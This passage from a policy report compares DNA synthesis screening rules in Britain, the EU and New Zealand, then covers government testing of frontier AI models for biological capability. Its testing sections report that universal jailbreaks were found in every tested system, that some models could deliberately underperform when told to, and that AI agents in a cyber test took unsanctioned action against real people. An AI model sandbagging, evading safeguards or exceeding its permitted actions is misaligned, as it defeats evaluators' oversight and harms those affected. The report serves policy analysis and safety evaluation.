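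Even so, 80% is far off if only roughly 15% of providers screen for sequences of concern, an estimate cited by Cerles and colleagues. IFP estimates that 25% of gene-length providers are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If all three required screening and every company complied, coverage would reach 69%. The rest would have to come from other countries or from companies that screen voluntarily.

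Sentinel Bio has kept the targets but is now less sure how long screening will stay effective. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues wrote that advances over the previous six months meant screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough, and that many current protocols might need further fixes to cope with more capable AI. They remain optimistic about the fixes, but say they would make screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

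## Screening rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand

By IFP's count, three quarters of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are outside the United States. American rules influence those companies only insofar as they want to keep American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have all tried to set rules for their own sellers. Britain published voluntary guidance, the European Commission proposed a law that would apply directly in all 27 member states, and New Zealand's government included screening in a bill about genetic modification. By autumn 2026, only the British guidance was in effect.

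### What Britain asks of sellers and buyers

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on 8 October 2024, about five months after the US framework came out. The guidance covers anyone in the country who makes, sells, resells or uses synthetic nucleic acids, along with the makers of benchtop synthesizers.

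Mehta and Hopkins consider the UK guidance similar to the 2023 HHS guidance, and the two have much in common, including the Best Match method. But DSIT asked for 50-nucleotide screening immediately, while HHS allowed three years. British providers may also use a different method if they judge it to be better.

Providers should collect every customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further detail, such as a publication record, the name of the institution's biosafety officer or a VAT number. They should ask customers to update these details at least every 18 months. The minimum is fairly low, since a VAT number shows that a business has registered for tax but is little help in judging whether it should have a gene from a dangerous pathogen.

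DSIT based its definition of a sequence of concern on four British lists, which cover terrorism, animal disease, workplace hazards and exports, while HHS used two lists. The British definition probably covers more organisms than the HHS one, because the workplace list includes microbes that endanger laboratory staff, whether or not anyone would use them as weapons. Both DSIT and HHS exempted sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms.

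The guidance is inconsistent about when a provider should question a customer further. One passage calls for follow-up whenever an order contains a sequence of concern. Another calls for it only when the order is "suspicious", meaning that the customer also shows a warning sign, such as an address the provider can't verify. The first rule is stricter and closer to American practice, but a provider trying to save money could justify following the second.

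If the customer's answers don't resolve the provider's concerns, the provider should refuse the order and contact the Metropolitan Police. It should keep records for three years. DSIT also asks providers that follow the guidance to say so on their websites. This is weaker than the American attestation because it requires no signature and buyers don't have to look for it.

Scientists who know that an order contains a sequence of concern should explain their work before the provider asks. They should also keep records for three years of these orders and of any material they pass on to others.

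DSIT wants makers of benchtop synthesizers to build sequence screening into their machines and sell them only to customers they have verified as legitimate. As in the 2024 US framework, makers should also check everyone who buys their proprietary reagents, including owners of older machines.

### Why nobody enforces the guidance

A company that ignores the guidance commits no offence. DSIT set up no inspections, audits or fines. It also didn't make compliance a condition of research grants, a difference from the American framework that Mehta and Hopkins single out. The British government funds a great deal of biological research, so it could probably have added such a condition without an act of Parliament.

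Binding British law covers some of the same material but mostly regulates the people who hold it. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep or use certain pathogens and toxins, and breaches can bring up to five years in prison. The Act's list also includes some DNA sequences, such as those that code for a listed toxin or would make another organism more harmful to people. Separate orders require a licence for listed animal pathogens and for DNA that could produce them.

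DSIT writes that providers "must" ask customers for proof that they have met these requirements, but it cites no statute requiring this. A provider that didn't ask would be departing from the guidance but would not clearly be breaking the law.

The law also covers less than the guidance. Suppose the biologist from earlier works in Manchester and orders her 1,500-nucleotide bacterial gene for a diagnostic test. If the gene wouldn't make another organism more dangerous, the 2001 Act may not apply to it. The guidance would still call for screening both the sequence and the customer, but a provider could apparently sell her the gene lawfully without doing either.

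There is little evidence of how many companies follow the guidance. DSIT commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to survey British providers and users about whether they had adopted screening since October 2024 and what was stopping those that hadn't. The results do not appear to be public yet.

A high rate of screening in a government survey wouldn't show that the guidance had changed anything, because members of the IGSC had promised to screen long before October 2024. The survey could also overstate the rate, because companies that don't screen are less likely to respond.

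### Britain's plans to legislate

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that ministers intended to go further and were considering new biological weapons legislation. The story, which The Straits Times carried as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, said one option was to amend existing laws so that laboratories making DNA would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities.

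The 2001 Act would be an obvious law to amend because it already lists DNA and has a notification system at the Home Office. A new duty on sellers could build on both. But ministers would have to widen the Act's list or accept that the law would cover fewer sequences than the guidance does.

Unnamed sources described these plans. On the record, a government spokesperson said only that officials were "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed" and that Britain was "not standing still". The story mentions no draft bill or timetable, so it is better evidence of what ministers want than of what Parliament will pass.

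Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister weeks earlier, decided to disband the technology department, which had written the screening guidance. He also promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the Cabinet. Screening may therefore have a more senior advocate, but it is less clear which officials would draft a law or update the guidance.

Mehta and Hopkins think Britain tends to follow the American approach to technology. A law covering every British provider would go further than the November policy, which covers only federally funded buyers. But as The Straits Times points out, its effect would be limited unless other major centres of gene synthesis acted too.

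### What the European Biotech Act would require

The European Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* on 16 December 2025, mainly to make Europe's biotechnology industry more competitive. Most of it concerns clinical trials, investment and faster approval of new products. Screening takes up 13 of its 67 articles.

The Commission justifies those articles partly on economic grounds. It argues that some member states have no screening rules and the others' rules differ, which raises companies' costs and leaves careful firms competing with careless ones. It chose a regulation, a type of EU law that applies in every member state without separate national legislation.

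The screening articles would allow only people and organisations with a legitimate need to receive or use "biotechnology products of concern", which the Commission lists in an annex. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, describes the annex as a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences. European sellers would also have to check that customers outside the EU have a legitimate need.

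For each sale, the seller would verify the customer's identity, record the transaction and assess the need for the product. Customers would have to provide their affiliation, the intended use, documents showing that their institution exists and, where applicable, its biosafety approvals. The seller could also consider the customer's publications and facilities, and any orders that other companies had refused.

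A seller could skip most of this for a customer it had checked within the previous five years if the new order resembled earlier ones. That should spare regular customers a lot of paperwork. But five years is much longer than Britain's 18 months, and a laboratory's staff and research can change completely in that time.

The duties would apply to businesses of any size and, "by analogy", to people who aren't in business. A university laboratory that sent a listed product to another university would therefore have to check the recipient and keep a record. Transfers to someone employed by the same organisation would be exempt. Scientists often share material with colleagues at other institutions, and many would probably be surprised to have the same duties as a seller.

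Mehta and Hopkins summarise the proposal as a screening mandate for every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU. That is its effect, but its articles cover customers in much more detail than sequences. No article explicitly requires providers to run screening software on their orders or sets a standard for how well the software must work. The duty to screen sequences is implied, because a provider can't know that an order contains a listed sequence without checking.

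The Commission could amend the annex, including its thresholds and technical details, without proposing a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have two months to object. This would make the list much easier to update than California's law, which needs an act of the legislature to change. A new Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, would recommend changes and monitor biological AI models.

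Benchtop synthesizers supplied in the EU would need a built-in way to screen for sequences of concern. Unlike the November policy, the Commission's proposal doesn't call for an outside screener to authorise each job. Its wording seems to exclude machines already in laboratories.

Sellers would have to refuse suspicious transactions and report them, including attempted purchases, within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police. A company would report a transaction only after deciding it was suspicious, whereas under the November policy verified screeners report flagged orders directly. European officials should therefore receive fewer reports about ordinary research but would depend more on each company's judgement.

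In its opinion on the proposal, EESC (2026) welcomed the controls but recommended that governments license the end users allowed to receive products of concern, under procedures like those for drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Companies would no longer have to decide who is a legitimate customer, which is the hardest decision in customer screening because they have no agreed definition. But every laboratory that works on a listed pathogen would have to submit another application, and slow licensing could delay research on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

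### Fines, audits and 27 national authorities

Each member state would designate an authority to enforce the rules. Its inspectors could demand records, visit companies and, where appropriate, make test purchases. Member states would also have to audit sellers according to risk and check that the sellers' procedures for assessing customers worked. On paper, this enforcement is much stronger than that of California's law, which relies on companies' own statements.

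Under the proposal, member states must have penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and they "may" fine a company up to 5% of its annual worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. Because these fines are optional, one country could impose large fines while another imposed small ones for the same offence.

The limit rises with a company's annual turnover. A manufacturer with a turnover of €400 million could be fined up to €20 million, far above the $750,000 maximum in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill. A provider with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €50,000.

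Companies would have the same duties everywhere in the EU, but supervision would probably vary by country. IFP's figures imply that the EU has only about 22 sellers of gene-length DNA for its 27 national authorities to supervise. Some countries may have no sellers, so their inspectors would get little practice at judging whether a provider's screening is adequate.

The rules also cover resellers, sellers of shorter DNA, benchtop machines and transfers between laboratories, so the authorities would have other work. That work would spread their attention over more kinds of business without making them experts in any one. The few countries with several large providers would probably set the standard in practice.

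Uneven supervision matters more in a single market because a company in one member state can sell to customers in all the others. A country with diligent inspectors would still be exposed to poor screening by companies in member states with weaker supervision.

The proposal offers only mild remedies. The Commission "may" support and monitor national authorities and issue guidance, while a steering group would help member states exchange information. None of the screening articles provides for an EU inspectorate that could audit a company when its national authority doesn't. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law, but that usually takes years.

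Some of the work could reasonably be left to national governments, because police forces are national and a Polish official is better placed than one in Brussels to find out whether a small Polish laboratory is what it claims to be. Technical audits of screening software don't need this local knowledge, though, and a shared European team could do them more consistently than 27 national teams.

### When the European duties would begin

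The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal. Mehta and Hopkins still listed it as under consideration in October 2026 and expect adoption in 2027. As late as 2 June, the Commission sent the Council the second part of its supporting staff working document, catalogued as *European Biotech Act* (2026).

The law would enter into force 20 days after publication. The screening duties would apply from that day, while the Commission proposes delays of six to nine months for some of the clinical trial rules. Member states would therefore need inspectors and contact points almost immediately, and companies would need working procedures.

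The Commission might not be ready either. Its staffing and budget tables for the Act begin in 2028, and the planned work includes drafting guidelines on enforcing the biosecurity rules. If the law passes in 2027, sellers could spend months judging legitimate need without official advice. Parliament and the Council should probably add a transition period to fix this.

### New Zealand's screening power and the dispute over GMOs

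The New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2024) is mostly about relaxing the country's rules on genetic modification, not about DNA synthesis screening. It would end what RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, calls a 30-year ban on gene technology outside laboratories.

*New Zealand proposes regulatory requirements for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the bill's screening provisions as they stood early in its passage. The bill would allow the government to make regulations requiring companies based in New Zealand that supply synthetic nucleic acids to screen customers and orders. The regulations would place similar duties on domestic makers of benchtop synthesizers. To the writer's knowledge, this would make New Zealand the first country to require screening by law.

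Mehta and Hopkins describe the bill more strongly, as requiring regulators to set up a screening framework. The difference matters because a future government could leave an optional power unused. On either reading, companies would have no duties until officials had written the detailed rules. Much of the Act would also take effect only some time after it passed.

The bill has not reached that stage. Parliament's health committee was due to report on 31 July 2025, but the deadline moved to 22 August and then to 10 October. The prime minister denied that New Zealand First, a party in his coalition, was delaying the bill, and said the government was taking its time over complicated legislation.

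The committee reported on 10 October and recommended changes, according to *Gene technology regulation*, a page from MBIE, the ministry responsible for the bill. New Zealand First supported the changes but refused to vote for the bill without bigger ones. It objected mainly to the bill allowing the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment. The party argued that New Zealand's reputation as a "GE Free Nation" (free of genetic engineering) helps it in export markets, according to RNZ's *NZ First to withhold support for Gene Tech bill* (2025).

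Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori also withheld their support, so the government couldn't replace New Zealand First's votes with theirs. McGregor writes in *Divided over DNA* that MPs agreed the old rules should be relaxed, but a majority thought the bill went too far. Mehta and Hopkins still describe the bill as stalled. New Zealand also had to hold a general election in 2026, which left little time for a compromise.

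None of the parties' reported objections concerns DNA screening, but the trade body BioTech New Zealand, which supported the bill, wanted Parliament to remove its "restrictive provisions on the import and use of synthetic nucleic acids".

This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the United States, where DNA providers asked for regulation. The difference is probably because New Zealand's biotechnology companies mostly buy synthetic DNA rather than sell it, so they would face extra delays and paperwork without gaining any protection from cheaper rivals. A rule that covered only domestic sellers would bother them less, but it would also achieve less, because New Zealand probably imports most of its synthetic DNA.

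Parliament could move the screening provisions into a separate bill, which might pass fairly easily because no party has actively opposed them. But a small technical bill has to compete for parliamentary time, and attaching screening to a government priority had seemed a good way to avoid that.

A dispute over another part of the European proposal could also delay screening, as the dispute over GMOs has in New Zealand. For example, the proposal would give some new medicines an extra 12 months of patent-style protection.

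### The three instruments compared

| | United Kingdom | European Union | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Regulation, binding in every member state if adopted | Binding rules possible once the bill passes and officials write them |
| Coverage | Providers, resellers, benchtop makers and users operating in the UK | Anyone who supplies listed products in the EU or from the EU to customers abroad | Providers and benchtop makers based in New Zealand |
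| Supervision | None for screening | National inspectors, audits and test purchases | Depends on the rules officials write |
| Penalties | None for ignoring the guidance; prison for breaking the laws on dangerous pathogens | Set by member states, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover | None until there are rules to break |
| Status | In effect since October 2024; ministers considering a law | Before Parliament and the Council; adoption expected in 2027 | Stalled since the committee reported in October 2025 |

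Guidance has the advantage of speed. Britain has had a national standard since 2024, so British providers that want to screen properly but aren't sure how have had something to follow. European companies may have to wait until 2027 for a standard, and New Zealand's may never get one.

Guidance can also include measures that nobody yet knows how to define precisely. DSIT encourages providers to consider a customer's orders together and invites researchers to develop better databases and methods. If a law made such vague requests compulsory, companies wouldn't know how to comply and courts wouldn't know how to judge whether they had. OSTP ran into this problem with screening by function.

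The guidance can also influence behaviour that is hard to police. An inspector can check whether a provider kept its records, but can't easily find out whether a scientist volunteered useful information before the provider asked. Many scientists will volunteer it if a government department tells them that this is normal practice. A British court might also consult the guidance when deciding whether a provider had been negligent, although DSIT didn't write it for that purpose.

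DSIT's approach depends on voluntary cooperation. The companies that most need to change are those that find screening too expensive or see no point in it, and DSIT has given them no new reason to start screening.

A sensible law would contain the basic duties to check customers, screen orders and report suspicious ones, and leave the methods to guidance. The European proposal mostly follows this pattern, though the Commission would use guidance to set "requirements" for benchtop machines and "obligations" for people who aren't in business. A company or laboratory that ignored these rules could argue that it hadn't broken the law, so Parliament and the Council would do better to put them in the regulation itself.

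## Government testing of frontier models for biological capability

DNA synthesis screening deals with people who already know what they want to order. Since 2023, governments have also tried to find out how much a frontier model could help someone work out what to order and use the DNA once it arrived. Most of the published government testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both rely on agreements with developers for access to models, while the European Commission can demand access by law.

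### A month before release

When a company agrees to let a government institute test a new general-purpose model before release, it usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives the institute remote access.

The institute needs to know which version of a model it is getting. Public chatbots have filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only the public version learns more about the filters than about the model behind them. In 2026, CAISI tested the capabilities of three American models with these outer filters switched off, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The models could still refuse some requests because their developers had trained them to do so. If a model refuses a question it could have answered, its score will understate its capability.

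Testers also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, had one week with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A short test can miss much of what a model can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two weeks of work to improve the tools and instructions around a single model. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself hadn't changed.

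Testers usually begin with questions because they are cheap and quick to run. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. The model writes its own answers instead of picking from a list, and other AI models mark them. AISI says it is still working on how to check the marking models.

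People with relevant PhDs or similar experience answered the same questions and averaged 38% in biology, which the institute uses as its expert baseline. A model that scores well below this probably can't offer much expert help, as long as the testing brought out its full ability. A score above the baseline is harder to interpret because it shows knowledge of biology, while untrained people in a laboratory more often lack skill.

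The next tests are longer tasks in which the model can search the web and run software. One of AISI's tasks is to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models learned to find the right sequences in online databases, even from vague instructions, but still struggled to assemble them in the correct order. A test like this shows which steps a model can do without help, but because it takes place entirely on a computer, it can't show whether anyone could make the design work.

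AISI also has models write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI markers score each protocol out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would fail. The institute had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid, a check that most question sets lack.

### Adding people to the test

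None of these tests measures uplift, because the model works alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how well they perform.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by researchers outside government, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which is a good reason not to treat a model's own score as a measure of what a beginner could do with it.

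Laboratory studies test more directly whether AI helps people do biological work. Researchers ran a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who had never done laboratory biology. Participants had to put supplied DNA into a common laboratory bacterium and get it to produce a harmless protein fragment. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says such studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run. A company that plans to release its model in four weeks won't have the results in time. The largest public randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested models that were no longer the newest by the time it was published.

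Even laboratory studies substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one, because researchers can't ethically have volunteers make a pathogen. They then have to judge how far success at the harmless task would carry over to the dangerous one.

### Trying to get past the safeguards

Finally, the testers switch the filters back on and try to get the model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. They measure how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many such requests.

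Unlike the others, this test lets the developer fix a specific weakness before release, but it is weaker evidence about danger. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

All of these tests are also valid only if a model performs as well in them as it does elsewhere. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes research at the institute into whether models recognise a test and behave differently. By December 2025 AISI had found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

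*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the considerable gap between results like these and an estimate of real-world risk. To turn a test score into a probability of harm, evaluators would also need to know how many people want to do harm, what skills they have and whether they could get the materials. DNA screening affects access to materials, so the same model is more dangerous when few companies screen.

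### What Britain has found

Britain founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it in February 2025. By early February 2024, it had begun testing models before their release, according to AISI. That April it tested publicly available models in four areas, one of which was chemistry and biology. AISI's *Fourth progress report* published the main results in May, in time for an international AI summit in Seoul.

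Fairly few results became public over the next year and a half. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its trends report that month was its first public overview and drew on two years of work and more than 30 models. The table lists the main biology results by date.

| When | What models could do | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
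| Early 2024 | Beat experts on open-ended biology questions for the first time | 38% |
| Mid-2024 | Beat experts at troubleshooting experiments from a written description | 44% |
| Late 2024 | Write protocols that scored as feasible | None given |
| Mid-2025 | Beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks |
| Models released by October 2025 | Score up to 60% higher than experts on biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting | 38% and 44% |

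The percentages in the last row are relative to the experts' scores, so a model 60% above an expert score of 38% gets about 61%. At troubleshooting, the best models get a little over 80%.

The troubleshooting result is probably the more worrying one, because troubleshooting is where a beginner most needs tacit knowledge. The photograph tests are directly relevant because they use problems a beginner would run into, such as contamination or a hard-to-read instrument, and the beginner doesn't need the vocabulary to describe what has gone wrong.

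AISI also asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus), giving some of them access to frontier models. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made participants "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. The institute's figure is 4.7 times the odds, which is close to 4.7 times the probability only if very few people succeed without AI. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. If only 2% had, it would mean about 9%. The institute's report doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer. The participants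 also didn't carry out the protocols they wrote.

AISI says that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison group. The link between use and success may partly reflect effort, since someone determined to finish the task would probably ask more questions and also do better without AI. These studies could become the institute's most important evidence, but as reported, they support few conclusions.

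AISI's tests show that some developers' safeguards have become harder to break. The institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and simple attacks still worked on other companies' recent models. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that also worked against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert effort may not remain a good measure of difficulty.

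### What the institute publishes now

The institute's newest biology publications came out on 26 October 2026 and mainly concern biological AI models. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), produced with SecureBio, tests whether general-purpose models can reconstruct a specialised tool whose developer has withheld some details. A companion study, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), looks at removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available biological models.

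Its newest public figures on general-purpose models as biology assistants therefore still seem to date from December 2025 and cover no models released after that October, which is a long gap in this field. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on its knowledge tests, though the results on longer tasks were less conclusive.

The institute is much more open about cyber capability. In 2026 it published separate evaluations of named models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network attack the first time it used the test, which had taken five months to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

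The difference is reasonable because a company can patch a software flaw after someone publishes it, but there is no comparable fix for the human body's vulnerabilities. Naming the model that is best at dangerous biology would also tell people which one to use. The institute says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Still, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises "a clear, authoritative picture" of what these systems can do, and outsiders have to take the biology part largely on trust. The report groups models together and doesn't name the two systems in its safeguard comparison.

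No company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of one of the institute's biology tests. A company could have done so privately, since the institute sends its findings directly to companies, British officials and allied governments. Developers have changed their safeguards after the institute found weaknesses.

The institute has no legal power to require access. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it later signed agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. If a company refused, the institute could test the model once it was on sale, like any other customer.

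### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In April 2024 it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both covered biology among other subjects. They are probably still the clearest public examples of governments testing a named model for biological capability before its release. But both reports were published after the models were released, so outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay.

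The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title, but kept the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give the government access, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

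CAISI publishes most openly about Chinese models, and it hardly needs permission to do so. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the agency runs them on its own servers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the main result of one such test in April 2026. These evaluations mostly measure software engineering, cyber skills, mathematics and general science. The science questions mix biology with physics and chemistry, which makes them a poor measure of weapons risk.

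The main exception came in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai in Beijing. CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions to measure how often each model answered fully and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

The test measured safeguards, and the agency says it did not score accuracy, so a model that gave long, confident and wrong answers would look worse than one that gave short and correct ones. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the American models ran with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own online service. That seems fair to me as a measure of what is available, because anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did.

 

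GLM-5.2's weak safeguards matter more because the model also answers science questions well. In the same assessment, it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. CAISI also notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so CAISI's safeguard figures measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone.

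In the same month, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It covered only cyber capability. American officials have repeatedly said that they test for biological risk, but they have published little about it since 2024.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that lets developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models". He had withdrawn an earlier version just before he was due to sign it. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to worries that the order would make American AI companies less competitive.

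The draft order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and TechTarget notes that even this could delay releases. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

Biology is at most a secondary concern in the AI executive order on frontier models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read the order as aimed at models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, whose expertise is in codes and computer networks, decides which models qualify. Insurance Journal found no specifics on safety testing in the order.

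The order may still help with biology. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong in both biology and cyber, so a model that qualifies because of its cyber skills could also go through biology tests during the same 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the assessments to build on CAISI's existing work. A model built for scientific research might not qualify if its cyber skills are ordinary.

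Thirty days is enough time for question sets, computer-based tasks and a serious attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, but not for a new laboratory study with novices. The government would have to do those studies with older models and estimate how much more the new model would help novices.

As in Britain, a developer can refuse testing without penalty. The order also doesn't require companies to get approval before a release, as The Straits Times notes. No American release is publicly known to have changed because of a government biology test. It isn't clear whether a developer can stop CAISI from publishing a result obtained under one of the agreements.

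### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk.

The details are in a July 2025 code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission. Signatories have to assess four risks for such a model, one of which is that it could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They have to consider whether the model makes it significantly easier to obtain or use such a weapon, or would make an attack significantly worse.

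The developer tests the model and normally must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators. The developer then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but can release the model without waiting for approval.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

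The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

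Neither the British nor the American institute has anything like these powers. But no Commission evaluation, fine or withdrawal over biological risk appears to have become public in the first four months. The Commission may be reading the developers' reports and asking questions in private, as a regulator normally would at first.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
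| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days under the June order | Developer tests and reports; no approval needed |
| Public results on biology | Grouped results to October 2025 | Joint tests in 2024; safeguard scores in 2026 | None known from the Commission |
| Release delayed over a government biology test | None known | None known | None known |
| Publication | Institute shares most results privately | Most open about downloadable models | Developers publish summaries where needed; the Commission must protect confidential information |
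| If a developer refuses | No penalty | No penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Voluntary access or compulsory testing

The best argument for voluntary access is that it started quickly. Britain's institute was testing unreleased models within about three months of its founding. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If a law written in 2021 had required particular tests, they would have been designed for models that nobody uses any more.

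Voluntary testing also depends on goodwill, which can be an advantage. Companies have given testers versions of their models with the filters off, and they fix the weaknesses that testers find. A company compelled to take part might respond through its lawyers first and provide only what the law specified. Findings are easier to keep secret too under a voluntary system, because a regulator that blocks a product usually has to give its reasons, which in this field may be hazardous to publish.

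Testing also requires developers to trust the government. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and says work remains. The incident did not involve biology, but a developer could reasonably ask how safely a government would handle an unfiltered model.

Partnerships with AI companies can also make a government's testing less independent. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new British organisation that will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely in computing and model credits. The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from the institute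 that tests those companies' models. But a government that depends on two companies for most of a flagship project's resources may be less willing to publish embarrassing findings about them.

The main argument for mandatory testing is that some companies would rather not take part. Under a voluntary system, a careful developer can spend a month on tests while a competitor releases its model. DNA providers make the same complaint about rivals that don't screen. Some AI developers also support mandatory testing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing of models for risks that include biological weapons, The Straits Times reports. Large developers can afford such tests more easily than small ones, which is a reason to limit any requirement to the most capable models, as the EU has done.

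Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the right to test every frontier model with the right to block its release. A government could have the first without the second. The case for a right to test is strong because it would place relatively little burden on developers and let officials learn about a model without waiting until its developer found it convenient. Confidentiality rules could protect the results, as they do in the EU.

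The power to block a release is harder to justify on biology tests alone, because nobody has agreed what counts as failing. Models have beaten PhD holders on AISI's biology questions since early 2024, so a rule blocking any model that did so would have stopped nearly every frontier release since. A rule based on how much a model helps people do laboratory work would make more sense, but studies of this are slow and few. For now a regulator would have to rely on expert judgement, which a developer would have good grounds to challenge in court.

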